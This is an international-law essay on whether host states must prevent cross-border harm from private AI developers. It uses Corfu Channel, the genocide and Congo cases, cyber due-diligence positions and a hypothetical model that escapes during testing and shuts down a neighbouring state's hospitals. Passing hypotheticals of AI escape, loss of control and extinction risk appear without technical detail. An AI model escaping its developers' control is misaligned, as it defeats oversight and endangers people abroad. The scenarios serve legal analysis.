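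McDonald adds that states do not plead a general duty before the ICJ. When the Democratic Republic of the Congo accused Uganda of breaching an "obligation of vigilance" in territory that Uganda occupied, it listed provisions of seven treaty regimes. This is weak evidence against a general duty, since any competent lawyer cites the most specific rule available. The EJIL: Talk! post makes a stronger argument, that states would have little reason to spend years negotiating specific duties if they already had a general one. The negotiations are partly explained by the details that treaties supply, such as thresholds and inspection procedures. But it would still be odd for governments to labour over new duties to control businesses if they believed that a general duty already required most of the same things.

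Some writers try to widen the environmental duty instead. In 2024, a contributor to Verfassungsblog, another legal blog, argued that people deserve the same protection as the environment and that states owe respect for basic human rights to the whole international community, so states must take care not to injure individuals anywhere. But an obligation owed to everyone does not necessarily cover harm that private companies cause abroad. It may mean only that any other state can complain of a breach.

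The critics also object to the consequences a general duty would have. The EJIL: Talk! post lists activities that can harm other countries, including broadcasting, arms sales, the spread of disease and a crisis that drives refugees across a border. It also raises the question of whether the United States would have to prevent people from using ChatGPT or OpenAI's voice-cloning tool for harassment, crime or political disinformation abroad. If so, a state that considers itself injured could claim a right to take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps to make a wrongdoer comply. The critics fear that this would escalate conflicts.

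This objection works well against a duty to prevent harm of every kind, but less well against the Corfu Channel rule, which protects only rights. Heathcote's distinction already excludes the banking crisis, and the United States would not break a duty of care merely because somebody misused a chatbot. The worry about countermeasures is harder to dismiss, because a government could announce on weak evidence that H had been careless and then retaliate without any court having examined what H did.

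### An accident at a private company

Some governments describe the duty as one to stop "internationally wrongful acts" from being committed from their territory. Read literally, this wording would leave out almost everything that private AI developers do, because only conduct attributable to a state can be internationally wrongful. D's test, for example, is not attributable to H.

Coco and de Souza Dias avoid the problem by returning to the Court's own phrase, "acts contrary to the rights of other States", which they think covers mostly, but not only, internationally wrongful acts. Even governments that use the narrower formula do not seem to mean it literally. France, which they quote, refers to "acts prohibited by international law" but says in the next sentence that the obligation extends to non-state actors. The duty is best read as covering private acts that would be wrongful if a state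 had committed them.

V would then ask whether H would have violated V's rights by shutting down the hospitals itself. V has a good case that this would violate its sovereignty, but some lawyers dispute that sovereignty is a separate rule against remote cyber operations. Ridings lists which rights trigger the duty as an open question.

The Corfu Channel rule fits D's accident badly. When the Court wrote of a territory's use for acts against other states, it was considering mines that someone had laid on purpose, and nobody at D was using H's territory against V. The no-harm rule fits much better because, on Coco and de Souza Dias's account, protective duties of this kind can cover lawful activities and even accidents. But that rule has little support outside environmental law, and governments rarely invoke it in the cyber context. According to the EJIL: Talk! post, only Costa Rica and Norway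 had referred to transboundary harm in this way, while the other supporters of a binding duty relied overwhelmingly on Corfu Channel.

### Cyberspace as a test

The outage was a cyber incident as well as an AI accident, so the cyber debate is directly relevant to V's claim. The debate also shows how governments react when asked to accept a general duty for a new technology.

In 2015, a UN group of governmental experts agreed that a state should not knowingly let anyone use information and communications technologies to commit internationally wrongful acts from its territory. The experts called this a voluntary, non-binding norm, and the General Assembly endorsed their report by consensus.

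*Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how a later group explained the norm in 2021. A state has the necessary knowledge if it is aware of the wrongful act or if someone has notified it in good faith. It should then take appropriate, reasonably available and feasible steps to detect, investigate and stop the activity. It has no duty to monitor everything that happens on networks in its territory.

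If the norm covers accidents, it therefore calls for H to act when V warns H on the first day of the outage. It does not call for H to inspect D's tests beforehand. Because the norm is voluntary, V cannot claim compensation from H if H ignores it.

#### Governments that accept a binding duty

Several governments treat the same idea as law. Ireland stated in 2023 that due diligence is "a primary rule of international law" and that a breach engages a state's responsibility (quoted in Piernas López 2024). Romania stated in 2021 that a state may be responsible for the effects of private conduct if it failed to take the measures necessary to prevent them (reproduced in the EJIL: Talk! post). Estonia expects states to make "reasonable efforts" to stop the use of their territory against the rights of others.

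Denmark adopted one of the broadest formulas in 2023. Under its position paper, states must take all reasonable measures against "potentially significant harm to legally protected interests of another State". This wording would help V, which would not have to show that D's test was a wrongful act or that anyone intended harm. However, the EJIL: Talk! post notes that Denmark also expects such obligations to become more definite over time.

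The African Union, which has 55 member states, adopted a common position in 2024. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, an entry in the NATO-accredited centre's online guide to cyber law, reproduces the text. The position describes due diligence as an obligation that operates "in the context of other primary rules", which is similar to McDonald's view. It then affirms that the Corfu Channel obligation binds every state by virtue of territorial sovereignty, which is close to the view of Coco and de Souza Dias. The two statements are compatible if the Corfu Channel obligation is itself one of the primary rules. The position therefore supports a general duty concerning the use of territory but does not make due diligence a free-standing duty.

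#### Governments that do not

The United States declared in 2021 that it "has not identified the state practice and opinio juris" needed for due diligence to be a general obligation. (*Opinio juris* is a state's belief that the law requires what it does.) The United States thus denies that anyone has proved the general rule, which goes further than saying that an old rule does not apply to computers. The EJIL: Talk! post groups Argentina, Israel, New Zealand and the United Kingdom with the United States. CCDCOE also lists Israel and New Zealand among the states that treat due diligence as a voluntary norm, although Coco and de Souza Dias thought New Zealand's scepticism less clear-cut.

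Some statements are hard to classify. Coco and de Souza Dias count Australia as a supporter because it said that sovereignty brings responsibilities to ensure that activities on a state's territory do not harm other states. The EJIL: Talk! post groups Australia with Canada, China and Poland, whose language is consistent with a voluntary norm.

#### What the positions prove

The EJIL: Talk! post names fourteen individual states whose statements may support a binding duty, though Japan's is ambiguous. Most states have taken no public position, and silence counts as acceptance only in special circumstances. Governments' conduct is even less clear than their statements. The post points to widespread offensive operations by states and little sign that they take preventive steps because they believe the law requires it. McDonald suggests the evidence may stay thin because governments often take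 precautions for reasons of cost, politics or reputation, and an outsider can rarely tell which precautions a state thought were legally required. He also worries that governments would take fewer voluntary precautions if each one could become evidence of a legal duty.

This record is probably too weak to prove a new customary rule specific to cyberspace. It is better evidence that many governments regard the Corfu Channel rule as an existing general rule, which is what Coco and de Souza Dias's argument requires. On hospitals, V can also cite a statement they mention, in which more than 130 scholars and practitioners accepted that states already have duties to prevent malicious cyber operations against health care. But private lawyers cannot create custom by signing a statement, and D's accident was not malicious.

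UN negotiations have not resolved the issue. Digital Watch reported that when a five-year working group finished in 2025, the EU, Switzerland, Canada and others complained that the draft text did not adequately reflect discussions of due diligence. A permanent body, the Global Mechanism, has replaced the working group. According to a UN transcript, Switzerland told the new body on behalf of 33 states from every region that clarifying how international law applies in cyberspace would be central to its work.

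The Mechanism held its first substantive meeting in July 2026. UNIDIR's summary of that meeting, *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, describes AI as a "force multiplier" that speeds up attacks and lets actors with fewer resources carry them out. It also records a request not to duplicate other UN talks on AI governance. A government that proposed a duty to supervise AI tests might well be told to raise it in another forum.

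### The International Law Commission's project

The Commission is now studying the question for international law as a whole. It added due diligence to its programme of work on 30 May 2025 and appointed Ridings special rapporteur, the member who drafts the reports on a topic. Her first report (A/CN.4/792, 4 March 2026) surveys the material from the nineteenth century onward. According to UNIDIR, the report acknowledges that the legal character of due diligence is unclear and proposes looking for elements common to general international law and special fields, possibly including information technology.

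In the Commission's debate on 6 July 2026, Oyarzábal agreed with Ridings that it was too early to decide whether due diligence is an obligation of its own or part of the rules on responsibility. He was wary of using environmental law as the model for other fields merely because its practice is the most developed. He said the International Law Association's study group on due diligence had ended because it could not find a workable method for comparing fields.

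Oyarzábal saw a risk in either answer. If the Commission equates due diligence with the duty of prevention, it may do little more than repeat its 2001 articles on transboundary harm. Several states argued in the climate proceedings for a wider duty that has a lower threshold of harm and extends beyond the environment. If the Commission agrees with them, it will have to explain how that duty fits with the 2001 articles.

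He also asked whether due diligence depends on territory. Suppose that D's engineers work in H but the model runs on rented servers in a third country. If the duty depends on territory, V would look to the country with the servers, where nobody may have heard of D. If it depends on how states should behave internationally, it could still apply to H, which can give orders to the company. Oyarzábal added that nobody has yet clearly distinguished what due diligence requires of states from what it requires of private companies.

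Governments comment on the Commission's work in the General Assembly's legal committee, the Sixth Committee, which opened its debate on 26 October 2026, according to the United Nations' *Report of the International Law Commission*. *International Law Commission*, a page on Ridings's website, notes a request to states and relevant international organisations for examples of practice to use in her second report. This gives governments a chance to influence the result. A state would help V's side of the argument by describing its AI inspections as a legal duty, and H's by calling them good policy.

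### What each answer would mean for AI

If a general duty of prevention exists, H owed V reasonable care once D's work posed a foreseeable and sufficiently serious danger. The lack of any licence or inspection would be evidence against H, and the parties would then argue about what H knew and how much it should have done. The duty would also cover AI accidents unrelated to networks, so V could rely on it if D's model gave a factory in V faulty instructions and caused an explosion.

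The Corfu Channel rule alone would give V less. H would have to act once it had the necessary knowledge that someone was using its territory in a way that violated V's rights, and V would have to persuade a tribunal that an accidental escape counts. Host states would mainly need officials who can receive foreign warnings and a law that lets those officials order a shutdown. The Alabama award suggests that lacking such a law would not excuse H. The Corfu Channel rule would not require H to have a licensing system.

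If there are only separate duties for separate fields, whether H owes a duty depends on what is damaged. H would owe due diligence if D's data centre polluted a river that flows into V, or if D's model threatened V's embassy in H. H might owe no such duty for the hospitals, and V could then protect them only through a treaty, a new customary rule, or a specific duty from another field such as human rights law. A new rule for cyberspace would cover the outage but perhaps not the factory.

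On current evidence, the Corfu Channel rule is the safest basis for V's claim, and a general duty of prevention that covers AI is arguable but unproven. How lawyers describe the rule also affects which states it binds. A state that objects persistently while a customary rule is forming is usually exempt from it, but a state cannot escape an established general rule by objecting later. The United States, home of OpenAI, already disputes the general duty. It may be exempt if due diligence for AI is a new rule, but if an existing rule already covers AI, its objection is probably too late, coming more than seventy years after the Corfu Channel judgment.

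## Which harms count and how serious they must be

Even if a duty binds H, it does not cover every bad effect that reaches V. The duty of prevention applies only where there is a risk of significant harm, and the Corfu Channel rule applies only to acts contrary to another state's rights. Smoke that ruins a neighbour's crops probably meets both conditions. AI more often meets only one, because software can violate a right without damaging anything, or disrupt a whole economy without violating any right.

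### What "significant" means

The fullest definition comes from the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), which are not a treaty. Article 1 limits them to activities that international law does not prohibit and that involve a risk of significant transboundary harm "through their physical consequences". Article 2 covers harm to persons, property or the environment. This helps V because its patients count as persons and its hospitals as property, although the ICJ has so far confirmed the customary duty only for the environment.

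Significant harm is more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial. It must have a real detrimental effect on something like health, industry, property or agriculture, and V must be able to measure that effect by objective standards. States have to tolerate smaller effects from each other. If D's model slowed V's tax website for ten minutes, engineers could detect the harm but it would hardly be significant, whereas losing hospital systems for four days would easily be significant.

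The International Law Commission conceded that the word "significant" is ambiguous and that how it applies depends partly on the values of the time. Losing access to a chatbot for a day might be trivial now but significant once clinics depend on it to prescribe drugs.

Some states want a lower threshold. In the climate proceedings before the International Court of Justice, Colombia argued that due diligence requires measures against any harm and any risk, regardless of significance, according to ICLRC's *State Positions Within the ICJ Advisory Proceedings* (2025), a review by a Russian research centre. Oyarzábal described similar arguments by other states but did not name them. The Court did not adopt Colombia's view and kept the threshold at significant harm. V might need Colombia's argument for the tax website, but not for the hospitals.

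### Combining probability and magnitude

Because the duty concerns risk, a state must assess whether potential harm would be significant before it happens. Under Article 2, the relevant risks include a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. The Commission explained that the threshold depends on the combined effect of an accident's probability and magnitude.

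Three invented tests at D illustrate this:

| Test | Chance of an accident | Loss in V if it happens | Chance multiplied by loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 2 | $20 million | $10 million |
| B | 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $10 million |
| C | 1 in 1,000 | $20 million | $20,000 |

Test A has a high probability of causing significant harm. Test B has a low probability of causing harm that a tribunal could call disastrous. Both would probably fall within the Articles. Test C probably would not, because the Commission excluded activities with a very low probability of causing harm that is merely significant.

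The Articles set no minimum probability or loss, and they do not require anyone to multiply probability by loss. Multiplying them can also mislead. If a fourth test were certain to cost ten million people in V one dollar each, the expected loss would again be $10 million, but a tribunal might well treat the harm as a nuisance that neighbours must put up with.

D's real test could fall between these examples. If a competent engineer had put the chance of the $200 million outage at 1 in 100, the expected harm would be $2 million. V would call that a substantial risk to hospitals, H would call it remote, and the Articles do not settle which is right. The outage itself does not prove V right either. In the Commission's view, an activity that led to harm did not involve a risk if no properly informed observer could have seen the danger at the time.

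An activity can also become risky after it starts. The Commission's example is a safe reservoir that an earthquake makes dangerous. D's early models might have posed no significant risk to other states, but that would have changed once a model could break into well-defended networks. The Commission also refused to attach a list of dangerous activities, partly because new technology would soon make it out of date.

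The ICJ has since adopted a similar approach for the environment. Brunnée notes in *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* that, under this approach, the duty arises when there is a risk of significant harm, and a state can breach it even if no harm follows. If the same holds for AI, V could complain of H's inaction during the three months before the outage. H would rely on Article 14 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which dates the breach from the event, but that answer is weaker if the duty is to act against the risk itself.

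Second, the risk can come from the combined effect of many actors. The Court applied the duty to the climate, although several governments had resisted this. New Zealand, for example, distinguished ordinary transboundary harm, which has an identifiable source, from the accumulated emissions of many countries. By analogy, a host state could not excuse itself merely because companies in four other countries had contributed to the same danger as its own developers.

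### The physical limit

The physical requirement is much harder for V. The International Law Commission adopted it to keep the project manageable and to exclude harm from states' monetary and socio-economic policies. A central bank that raises interest rates may cause job losses abroad, but the Articles do not cover that harm.

The harm must also arise from the nature of the activity. In the Commission's example of a weapons depot, the risk that the weapons may explode by accident qualifies because it comes from their physical properties, but the risk of war does not, because storing weapons does not by itself mean that someone will fire them at another country. The distinction matters for AI because many of the worst harms forecast involve people misusing a model, not the model causing an accident.

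The Commission chose the limit partly for convenience, so its choice is weak evidence that customary law ignores all other harm. Kreuzer (2024), in *The Harm Prevention Rule in Cyberspace*, goes further, accepting non-physical harm as relevant and treating economic harm as an emerging category of significant cyber harm. But the Commission's choice does not prove that custom covers non-physical harm either, so V would need evidence that states accept a wider duty.

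### Acts contrary to another state's rights

The Corfu Channel rule does not require physical damage. If a private group in H secretly occupied V's embassy there for an afternoon and damaged nothing, it would still have violated the embassy's protection from intrusion. However, V must identify a right of this kind, and even a large loss is not enough without one.

A 2024 outline for the Commission's due diligence project, published by the United Nations, refers to the "rights and interests" of other states before quoting the Court's narrower phrase about rights. The Court's phrase is safer, because almost any cross-border loss could qualify if interests were enough.

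For computer networks, the right that matters most is sovereignty, and governments disagree about what violates it. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, distinguishes three groups:

- France and the African Union hold that any unauthorised access by a state to another's networks is a violation, whatever its effects.
- Most Western and like-minded states require physical damage, loss of functionality, or interference with inherently governmental functions such as running elections.
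- The United Kingdom does not accept that sovereignty is yet a separate rule here and relies on the ban on intervention instead. The United States has avoided a clear position.

Kurosaki, a Japanese law professor who has advised his government, thinks customary law is moving towards the first view because states now want to protect AI models and training data from theft. His account of their interests is reasonable, but the largest AI power has not yet changed its legal position.

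These positions concern intrusions by states, so V would again have to ask whether D's act would have violated V's rights if H had done it.

### Applying the two triggers to AI

#### Hospital systems shut down

The outage is clearly significant, but the parties could dispute whether it is physical. V would argue that D's model made real machines stop working and that patients suffered as a result. H would reply that the Articles require the activity itself to have a physical quality, as a smelter or a chemical plant does, and that code has none. No court has decided the point, but V has the better argument if patients were hurt, because their harm is as physical as harm from smoke.

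V has a stronger case on rights. The hospitals lost functionality, so France, the African Union and most Western states would see a violation of sovereignty if H had caused the outage. The United Kingdom would not, unless the outage also amounted to intervention, which requires coercion. It remains doubtful whether an accident can be a use of H's territory against V at all.

#### A pathogen built with a model's help

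Suppose a group in H uses D's model to design a pathogen, makes it in a rented laboratory and releases it, and the disease spreads to V. The laboratory work meets both conditions, because its physical consequences are of the most serious kind and, on almost any view, H would violate V's sovereignty if it deliberately released the pathogen there.

D's part in the attack is a harder case. The weapons depot example suggests that the attack is not a physical consequence of supplying a capable model, because someone else had to decide to use the model. V would be wise to complain about H's supervision of laboratories as well as its failure to regulate D. The connection with H is even weaker if the group lives in V and only buys access to the model over the internet.

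But if D grew the pathogen itself to check its model's advice and a sample leaked, the case would resemble the depot explosion, and the physical condition would be met. V's rights claim would face the same difficulty as in the hospital case, because nobody meant to act against V.

#### Stolen data with nothing broken

In this version the escaped model copies millions of V's patient records and leaves every system running. The Articles on Prevention probably do not apply, because nothing physical has happened in V beyond the movement of data.

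Walton's *Duties Owed* takes a wider view of transboundary harm that would help V, because it includes intangible economic damage above the level of mere nuisance. Walton applies this view to operations like the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, which the United States blamed on North Korea. The attackers leaked thousands of confidential documents but also destroyed some 3,000 computers and 800 servers, so the attack is easier to classify as harm than silent copying. Another limit is that Walton is writing about state-sponsored attacks.

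Whether the rights trigger is met depends on which group of governments is correct. Under the French and African Union view, the access alone is enough. Under the majority Western view it is not, because every system still works and no governmental function has stopped. There is also a traditional view that spying does not in itself violate international law. Kurosaki recalls that when hackers took the background-check records of more than 21 million people from a United States government agency in 2015, a former head of the CIA called it "honorable espionage work".

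#### Election disinformation

A political consultancy in H uses D's model to send V's voters a million false messages about a candidate. The Articles do not cover this, since the harm comes from what people read and believe. Even Kreuzer, who takes a broad view of cyber harm, leaves out harm from content.

V may still have a right at stake. The ban on intervention protects a state's free choice of its government, but only against coercion, and lies that persuade voters are not obviously coercive. V's claim would be stronger if the messages gave a false polling date and kept people at home, and stronger still if the model disabled the electoral register, since running an election is a governmental function. The closer the campaign is to ordinary political argument, the less likely it is to have infringed any right.

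#### Mass job losses abroad

V's companies buy D's model lawfully and dismiss 300,000 clerks. This may be the largest economic loss on the list so far, but it probably meets neither condition. The losses result from business decisions and have no physical link to D's work. The Commission deliberately left comparable socio-economic harm out of the Articles. V also has no general right to a given level of employment, just as states have no right to financially sound banks abroad.

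Colombia's lower threshold would not help V's claim, because the loss is already large and the obstacle is the type of harm. V could argue that intangible economic harm counts, but states normally tolerate losses from foreign competition. V would do better to rely on a specific promise in a trade agreement.

#### A small probability of human extinction

Suppose D plans to train a model that, on a well-supported estimate, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction. Of the examples here, this best fits the Commission's category of a low probability of disastrous harm. It also resembles what the Commission called an ultrahazardous activity, which rarely causes harm, but the harm is grave when it does. In 2025 the Institut de Droit International used the same formula for areas beyond national jurisdiction and added long-term impacts.

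With about eight billion people alive, a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction corresponds to 800,000 expected deaths, and even a one in a million chance corresponds to 8,000. If expected deaths alone decided the matter, almost any probability above zero would trigger the duty, although the Commission wanted a threshold that would not catch virtually every activity. The limit therefore has to come from the quality of the estimate. A properly informed observer must see a real possibility, not just a story that nobody can disprove. V would also have to explain how extinction might happen, because the Articles still require physical consequences. V could do this more easily for a model that could take over weapons or make pathogens than for an unexplained loss of control.

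The Corfu Channel rule is of little use here because nobody has yet acted against V's rights during training, and after an extinction V would no longer exist to bring a claim. If international law restrains H in this case, it must do so through a duty to prevent risk, based on evidence available before any harm occurs.

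## What the state must have known and been able to do

International law does not hold H responsible for a danger that it could neither have noticed nor controlled. UNIDIR finds two conditions in the Corfu Channel judgment. The state must know of a potential harm to another state's rights, and it must have a real possibility of preventing or reducing that harm through reasonable action. H will therefore argue that it did not know what D's model might do, or that it could not have stopped it.

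### The mined strait

Most arguments about a state's knowledge start from the International Court of Justice's *Corfu Channel Case* (1949). On 22 October 1946, four British warships left the port of Corfu and sailed north through the strait between the island and Albania. The British navy had swept the channel for mines in 1944 and checked it again in early 1945. Off the Bay of Saranda, in Albanian waters, the destroyer Saumarez struck a mine. A second destroyer, Volage, took it in tow and struck another mine. The explosions killed 44 men and injured 42. Three weeks later, British minesweepers cut 22 moored mines in the same channel.

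Britain formally accused Albania of laying the mines but hardly argued the point, since Albania had no navy. It mainly argued that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance. A former Yugoslav naval officer testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto the ships a few days before the explosions. The Court thought this was not enough evidence for such a grave charge, and it never established who laid the mines. Britain's last argument was that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them.

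The Court first said, in Albania's favour, that a state's control of its territory does not prove that the state knew, or ought to have known, of an unlawful act there. Control alone "neither involves *prima facie* responsibility nor shifts the burden of proof". V therefore cannot win just by showing that D's servers were in H.

But a state's control of its territory still affects how its knowledge can be proved. The state may have to explain what happened, and it cannot simply reply that it knows nothing. Up to a point, it may also have to describe how it used the means it had to investigate. The victim usually cannot gather direct proof in another state's territory, so a court should let it rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt.

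Britain had swept the strait in November, against Albania's clear wishes, to collect its own proof. It later argued that it had to secure the mines before someone removed them. The Court held unanimously that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty. V would face the same objection if its investigators hacked into D's servers to copy the logs of the test.

### How the Court inferred Albania's knowledge

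The Court relied partly on Albania's behaviour as evidence that it knew about the mines. From May 1946 the Albanian authorities had watched the strait closely, and that month a coastal battery fired towards two British cruisers. In October lookouts had orders to report every movement. Both sides accepted that the minefield was recent, so someone must have laid it while Albania was keeping watch. After the minefield was discovered, Albania complained to the United Nations about the British sweep but did not protest against the mines, although laying them without its consent would have been a very serious violation of its sovereignty. Albania also held no inquiry into the explosions, whereas Greece at once appointed a commission to investigate them.

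The Court also examined whether anyone on the coast could have seen the operation. Its naval experts estimated that the minelayers had needed at least two hours and had passed within about 500 metres of the shore. The experts then ran a test at Saranda on a moonless night with a small, blacked-out motor vessel. Observers at a lookout at St George's Monastery saw the vessel at 670 metres and heard its engine at 1,800 metres. The experts concluded that coastguards with binoculars must have noticed the minelaying if they were keeping a normal watch at three named points in normal weather.

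From all this, the Court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without the Albanian government's knowledge. It accepted that Albania might not have been able to notify all shipping if the mines had been laid the night before the explosions. But a lookout reported the British warships at about one o'clock, and Saumarez struck the mine shortly before three. The authorities had almost two hours to warn the ships and did not try. The Court held Albania responsible by 11 votes to 5.

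V could build a similar case from small facts. H's security agency may have tested D's earlier models, or H's diplomats may have discussed the new one with allies. H may have protested when V blocked D's servers during the outage but never asked D what had gone wrong. None of these facts would prove much alone, but together they might have only one plausible explanation, which is that H knew of the danger.

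### The judges who disagreed

The inference that Albania knew of the minelaying was open to serious doubt. The experts had assumed normal weather and a lookout at Denta Point, but nobody knew the date of the minelaying or the weather that night, and the Court accepted that Britain had not proved the lookout was there. Judge Zoričić added that men at the other two posts might have seen ships pass without realising that they were laying mines. *Dissenting opinion by Judge Krylov* (1949) argues that the experts did their test on a calm, clear night, knowing exactly when the boat had set out, and that a court should not condemn a state on probabilities. Both judges also gave little weight to Albania's odd diplomacy, because its government was new and inexperienced.

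Badawi Pasha (1949) also objected, in his dissenting opinion, that the Court had found knowledge using much the same evidence it had just found too weak to prove connivance. Without a plot between the two governments, Albania could have learned of the mines only if its coastguards noticed the operation. But coastguards can notice a ship without being part of a plot, so the failure to prove connivance did not rule out knowledge. The gaps in the evidence about the weather and the lookouts are a better reason to doubt the Court's finding.

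*Dissenting opinion by Judge Azevedo* (1949) agreed that Albania was responsible, but on grounds of negligence. Azevedo was not convinced that Albania had known about the mines, but he thought it could or should have known and had failed to post lookouts in the most suitable places. Badawi Pasha denied that states had any general duty to keep watch along their coasts, and pointed out that Britain's counsel had accepted that Albania was responsible only if it knew about the mines.

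Alvarez (1949), a judge in the majority, took the widest view. He wrote in *Individual Opinion by Judge Alvarez* that a state knows or has a duty to know of harmful acts wherever it has local authorities, and that it must prove any ignorance it claims. This view would help V greatly, but it is hard to reconcile with the Court's refusal to shift the burden of proof.

### Actual knowledge, constructive knowledge and deliberate ignorance

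Lawyers often say that Albania "must have known" about the mines, meaning that, on the evidence, its officials did know. To say that a state "ought to have known" is a different claim, which can be true even if no official knew. Lawyers call this constructive knowledge.

If the Albanian lookouts had all been asleep, the government would have had no actual knowledge of the mines. Azevedo would still have held it responsible, but Badawi Pasha would not. The majority did not have to decide whether constructive knowledge is enough, because it found that Albania knew. Its remark that control of territory does not prove that a state "necessarily knew, or ought to have known" suggests that either might be enough, but does not settle the question. The judgment is therefore weaker authority for constructive knowledge than it may seem.

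In its 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia, the International Court of Justice accepted that a state's duty to act can begin when it should normally have learned of a serious risk. Oyarzábal told the International Law Commission that due diligence has historically required states to show the vigilance of a good government as well as respond to actual warnings. He asked for closer study of the "ought to have known" standard and suggested that states should be expected to know more as technology improves.

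Deliberate ignorance is harder to classify. Suppose H's minister suspects that D's report contains bad news and orders officials not to open it, so that nobody can later accuse H of knowing. The ICJ has not developed a separate test for this. If constructive knowledge is enough, V does not need one, because a reasonable government would have read the report. If V has to prove actual knowledge, the order is useful evidence, since the minister probably would not have given it if the report had seemed harmless. But it may prove only suspicion, and a court would have to decide whether that is enough.

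### Whether a state must set up monitoring

A rule limited to actual knowledge would reward governments for not looking. Albania's close watch on the strait became part of the case against it, and Britain would have had less evidence if Albania had posted no lookouts. Under such a rule, H might be tempted to close the office that studies AI risks so that no warning reaches an official.

The voluntary UN cyber norm does not require states to monitor everything on their networks. Constant monitoring would be expensive and would give governments a reason to read private communications.

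The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention are more demanding. Under the commentary to Article 3, a state must take appropriate measures to identify activities that involve a risk of significant transboundary harm, and must do so on an ongoing basis. Article 5 refers to suitable monitoring mechanisms. These duties are compatible with the cyber norm, because a state can identify dangerous activities without watching everyone. For example, a state with a chemical industry needs to know where the large plants are, which it can learn without searching private homes.

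A government could identify the companies that train the most capable AI models without reading anybody's messages. It could ask large data centres who their customers are, require developers to report dangerous abilities, and have officials review the reports. If the duty of prevention covers AI, H probably had to do at least something like this. If V can rely only on the Corfu Channel rule, which covers what a state "knowingly" allows, H can argue that it had no duty to look and that V must prove what H's officials actually knew.

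### Three versions of D's report

The strength of V's case depends partly on what H did with D's report.

**H never read D's report.** Publication does not prove actual knowledge, because governments do not read everything that companies put on their websites. V still has a good argument for constructive knowledge, because D was based in H and the report was public and concerned an obvious danger to computer networks. The argument would be weaker if D had disclosed the result only in a technical appendix. It would be much weaker if D had kept the report secret or falsified it, because H would then say that even a careful official could not have discovered the risk.

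**H read the report and did nothing.** H has actual knowledge of what the model can do. If an official in the cyber agency read the report, it matters little that the minister did not. In Corfu Channel, the Court inferred Albania's knowledge of the mines largely from what local coastguards would have seen. H's best reply is that the report showed the model could break into networks, not that D would lose control of it, whereas the mines in Corfu Channel were already in the water.

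The reply is stronger against a claim under the Corfu Channel rule than against one under a duty to prevent serious risks. If H knew that D was testing a capable hacking system on machines connected to the internet, it did not need to know when the accident would happen. V's case would be even stronger if the report described an earlier escape attempt.

**H lacked the experts to understand it.** An official opens the report, cannot follow it and puts it in a drawer. H knows the report exists but not what it means. Zoričić and Krylov's sympathy for an inexperienced government would help H, as would Alvarez's view that vigilance depends on a state's means. In its 2025 climate opinion, the ICJ also treated a state's capabilities as a key factor in deciding what diligence requires. Oyarzábal wanted each state's abilities to count, but without making the standard entirely relative. He also saw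 a role for international cooperation where a state cannot manage alone.

A poor state that asked its neighbours for help and received none would therefore have a reasonable defence, but a rich state that chose not to hire anyone would not. Most cases would fall between these two. Even a government without specialists can ask D for a plain explanation, pay an outside expert or send the report to a better-equipped ally. If ignorance were a complete excuse, developers would have a reason to move to the countries least able to understand their work.

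In any of these versions, V can telephone H on the first morning of the outage. From then on, H cannot claim that it does not know something is wrong, and its remaining defence is that it cannot help.

### Serbia's influence over the Bosnian Serbs

The International Court of Justice's fullest discussion of a state's power to prevent harm by others is in its 2007 judgment on Bosnia's claim against Serbia, *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide*. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured the town of Srebrenica, in eastern Bosnia, and killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys. The Court found that this was genocide, but that the killings were not Serbia's own acts and that Bosnia had not proved Serbia's complicity. It held Serbia responsible for failing to try to prevent the genocide.

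The Genocide Convention imposed an obligation of conduct, which required a state to use all means reasonably available to it to prevent genocide. The duty began when the state learned, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. From then on, if the state had means likely to deter the people it suspected of preparing genocide, it had to use them as the circumstances permitted. However, the Court held that a state could be responsible for breaching the duty only if genocide actually took place.

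How much a state had to do depended on its capacity to influence the people involved. The Court assessed that capacity by the state's distance from the events, the strength of its political and other links with the main actors, and its legal position, since a state may use only the means that international law allows. A distant government with no contacts might have been able to do little more than protest. Serbia had close political, military and financial links with the Bosnian Serbs, so it could do much more.

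Although nobody had proved that Serbia's leaders knew of the decision to kill the men of Srebrenica, the Court held that they must have been aware of a serious risk of a massacre. Law Times, in *Responsibility of states for genocide crimes*, links this finding to the deep hatred between Bosnian Serbs and Muslims, which should have alerted Serbia to the risk. Serbia could not show that it had done anything to stop the massacre.

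The Court also held that Serbia could not avoid a finding of breach by arguing that its efforts would have failed, partly because several states acting together might succeed where one would not. H might have met its duty by ordering D to disconnect its test machines, even if D had disobeyed. But H cannot excuse a failure to give that order by predicting that D would have ignored it. Whether V can recover its losses from H is a separate question.

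H's influence over D is in some ways greater than Serbia's over the Bosnian Serbs, because H can legislate for D, fine it, inspect its offices and send police to turn off its computers. But V cannot apply the whole judgment to AI, because the Genocide Convention, unusually, applies to states that have influence over the killers but no control over the territory where the killing happens. The ordinary duty of prevention depends on jurisdiction or control.

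Suppose State C supplies the specialised chips on which D trains its models. C could put great pressure on D by threatening to stop deliveries. That influence might be enough to create a duty under the reasoning in the genocide case. It probably would not be enough under the ordinary duty of prevention, because C neither governs D nor controls the tests.

### Uganda in Ituri and Zaire in the mountains

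*Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), a case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, shows how the ICJ treats actual control of territory. Ugandan forces entered eastern Congo during a war in the late 1990s. In June 1999 a Ugandan general created a new province there, which included the district of Ituri, and appointed its governor. The Court found that Uganda was occupying Ituri.

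As the occupying power in Ituri, Uganda had to do what it could to restore order and protect the inhabitants, and it had a duty not to tolerate violence by others. It was therefore responsible for its lack of vigilance over rebel groups there, even when they acted on their own account. Uganda had the power to govern Ituri in practice, although it had no right to do so. But the Court rejected a claim that Uganda had failed to prevent looting by rebel groups outside Ituri, because Uganda did not control those groups.

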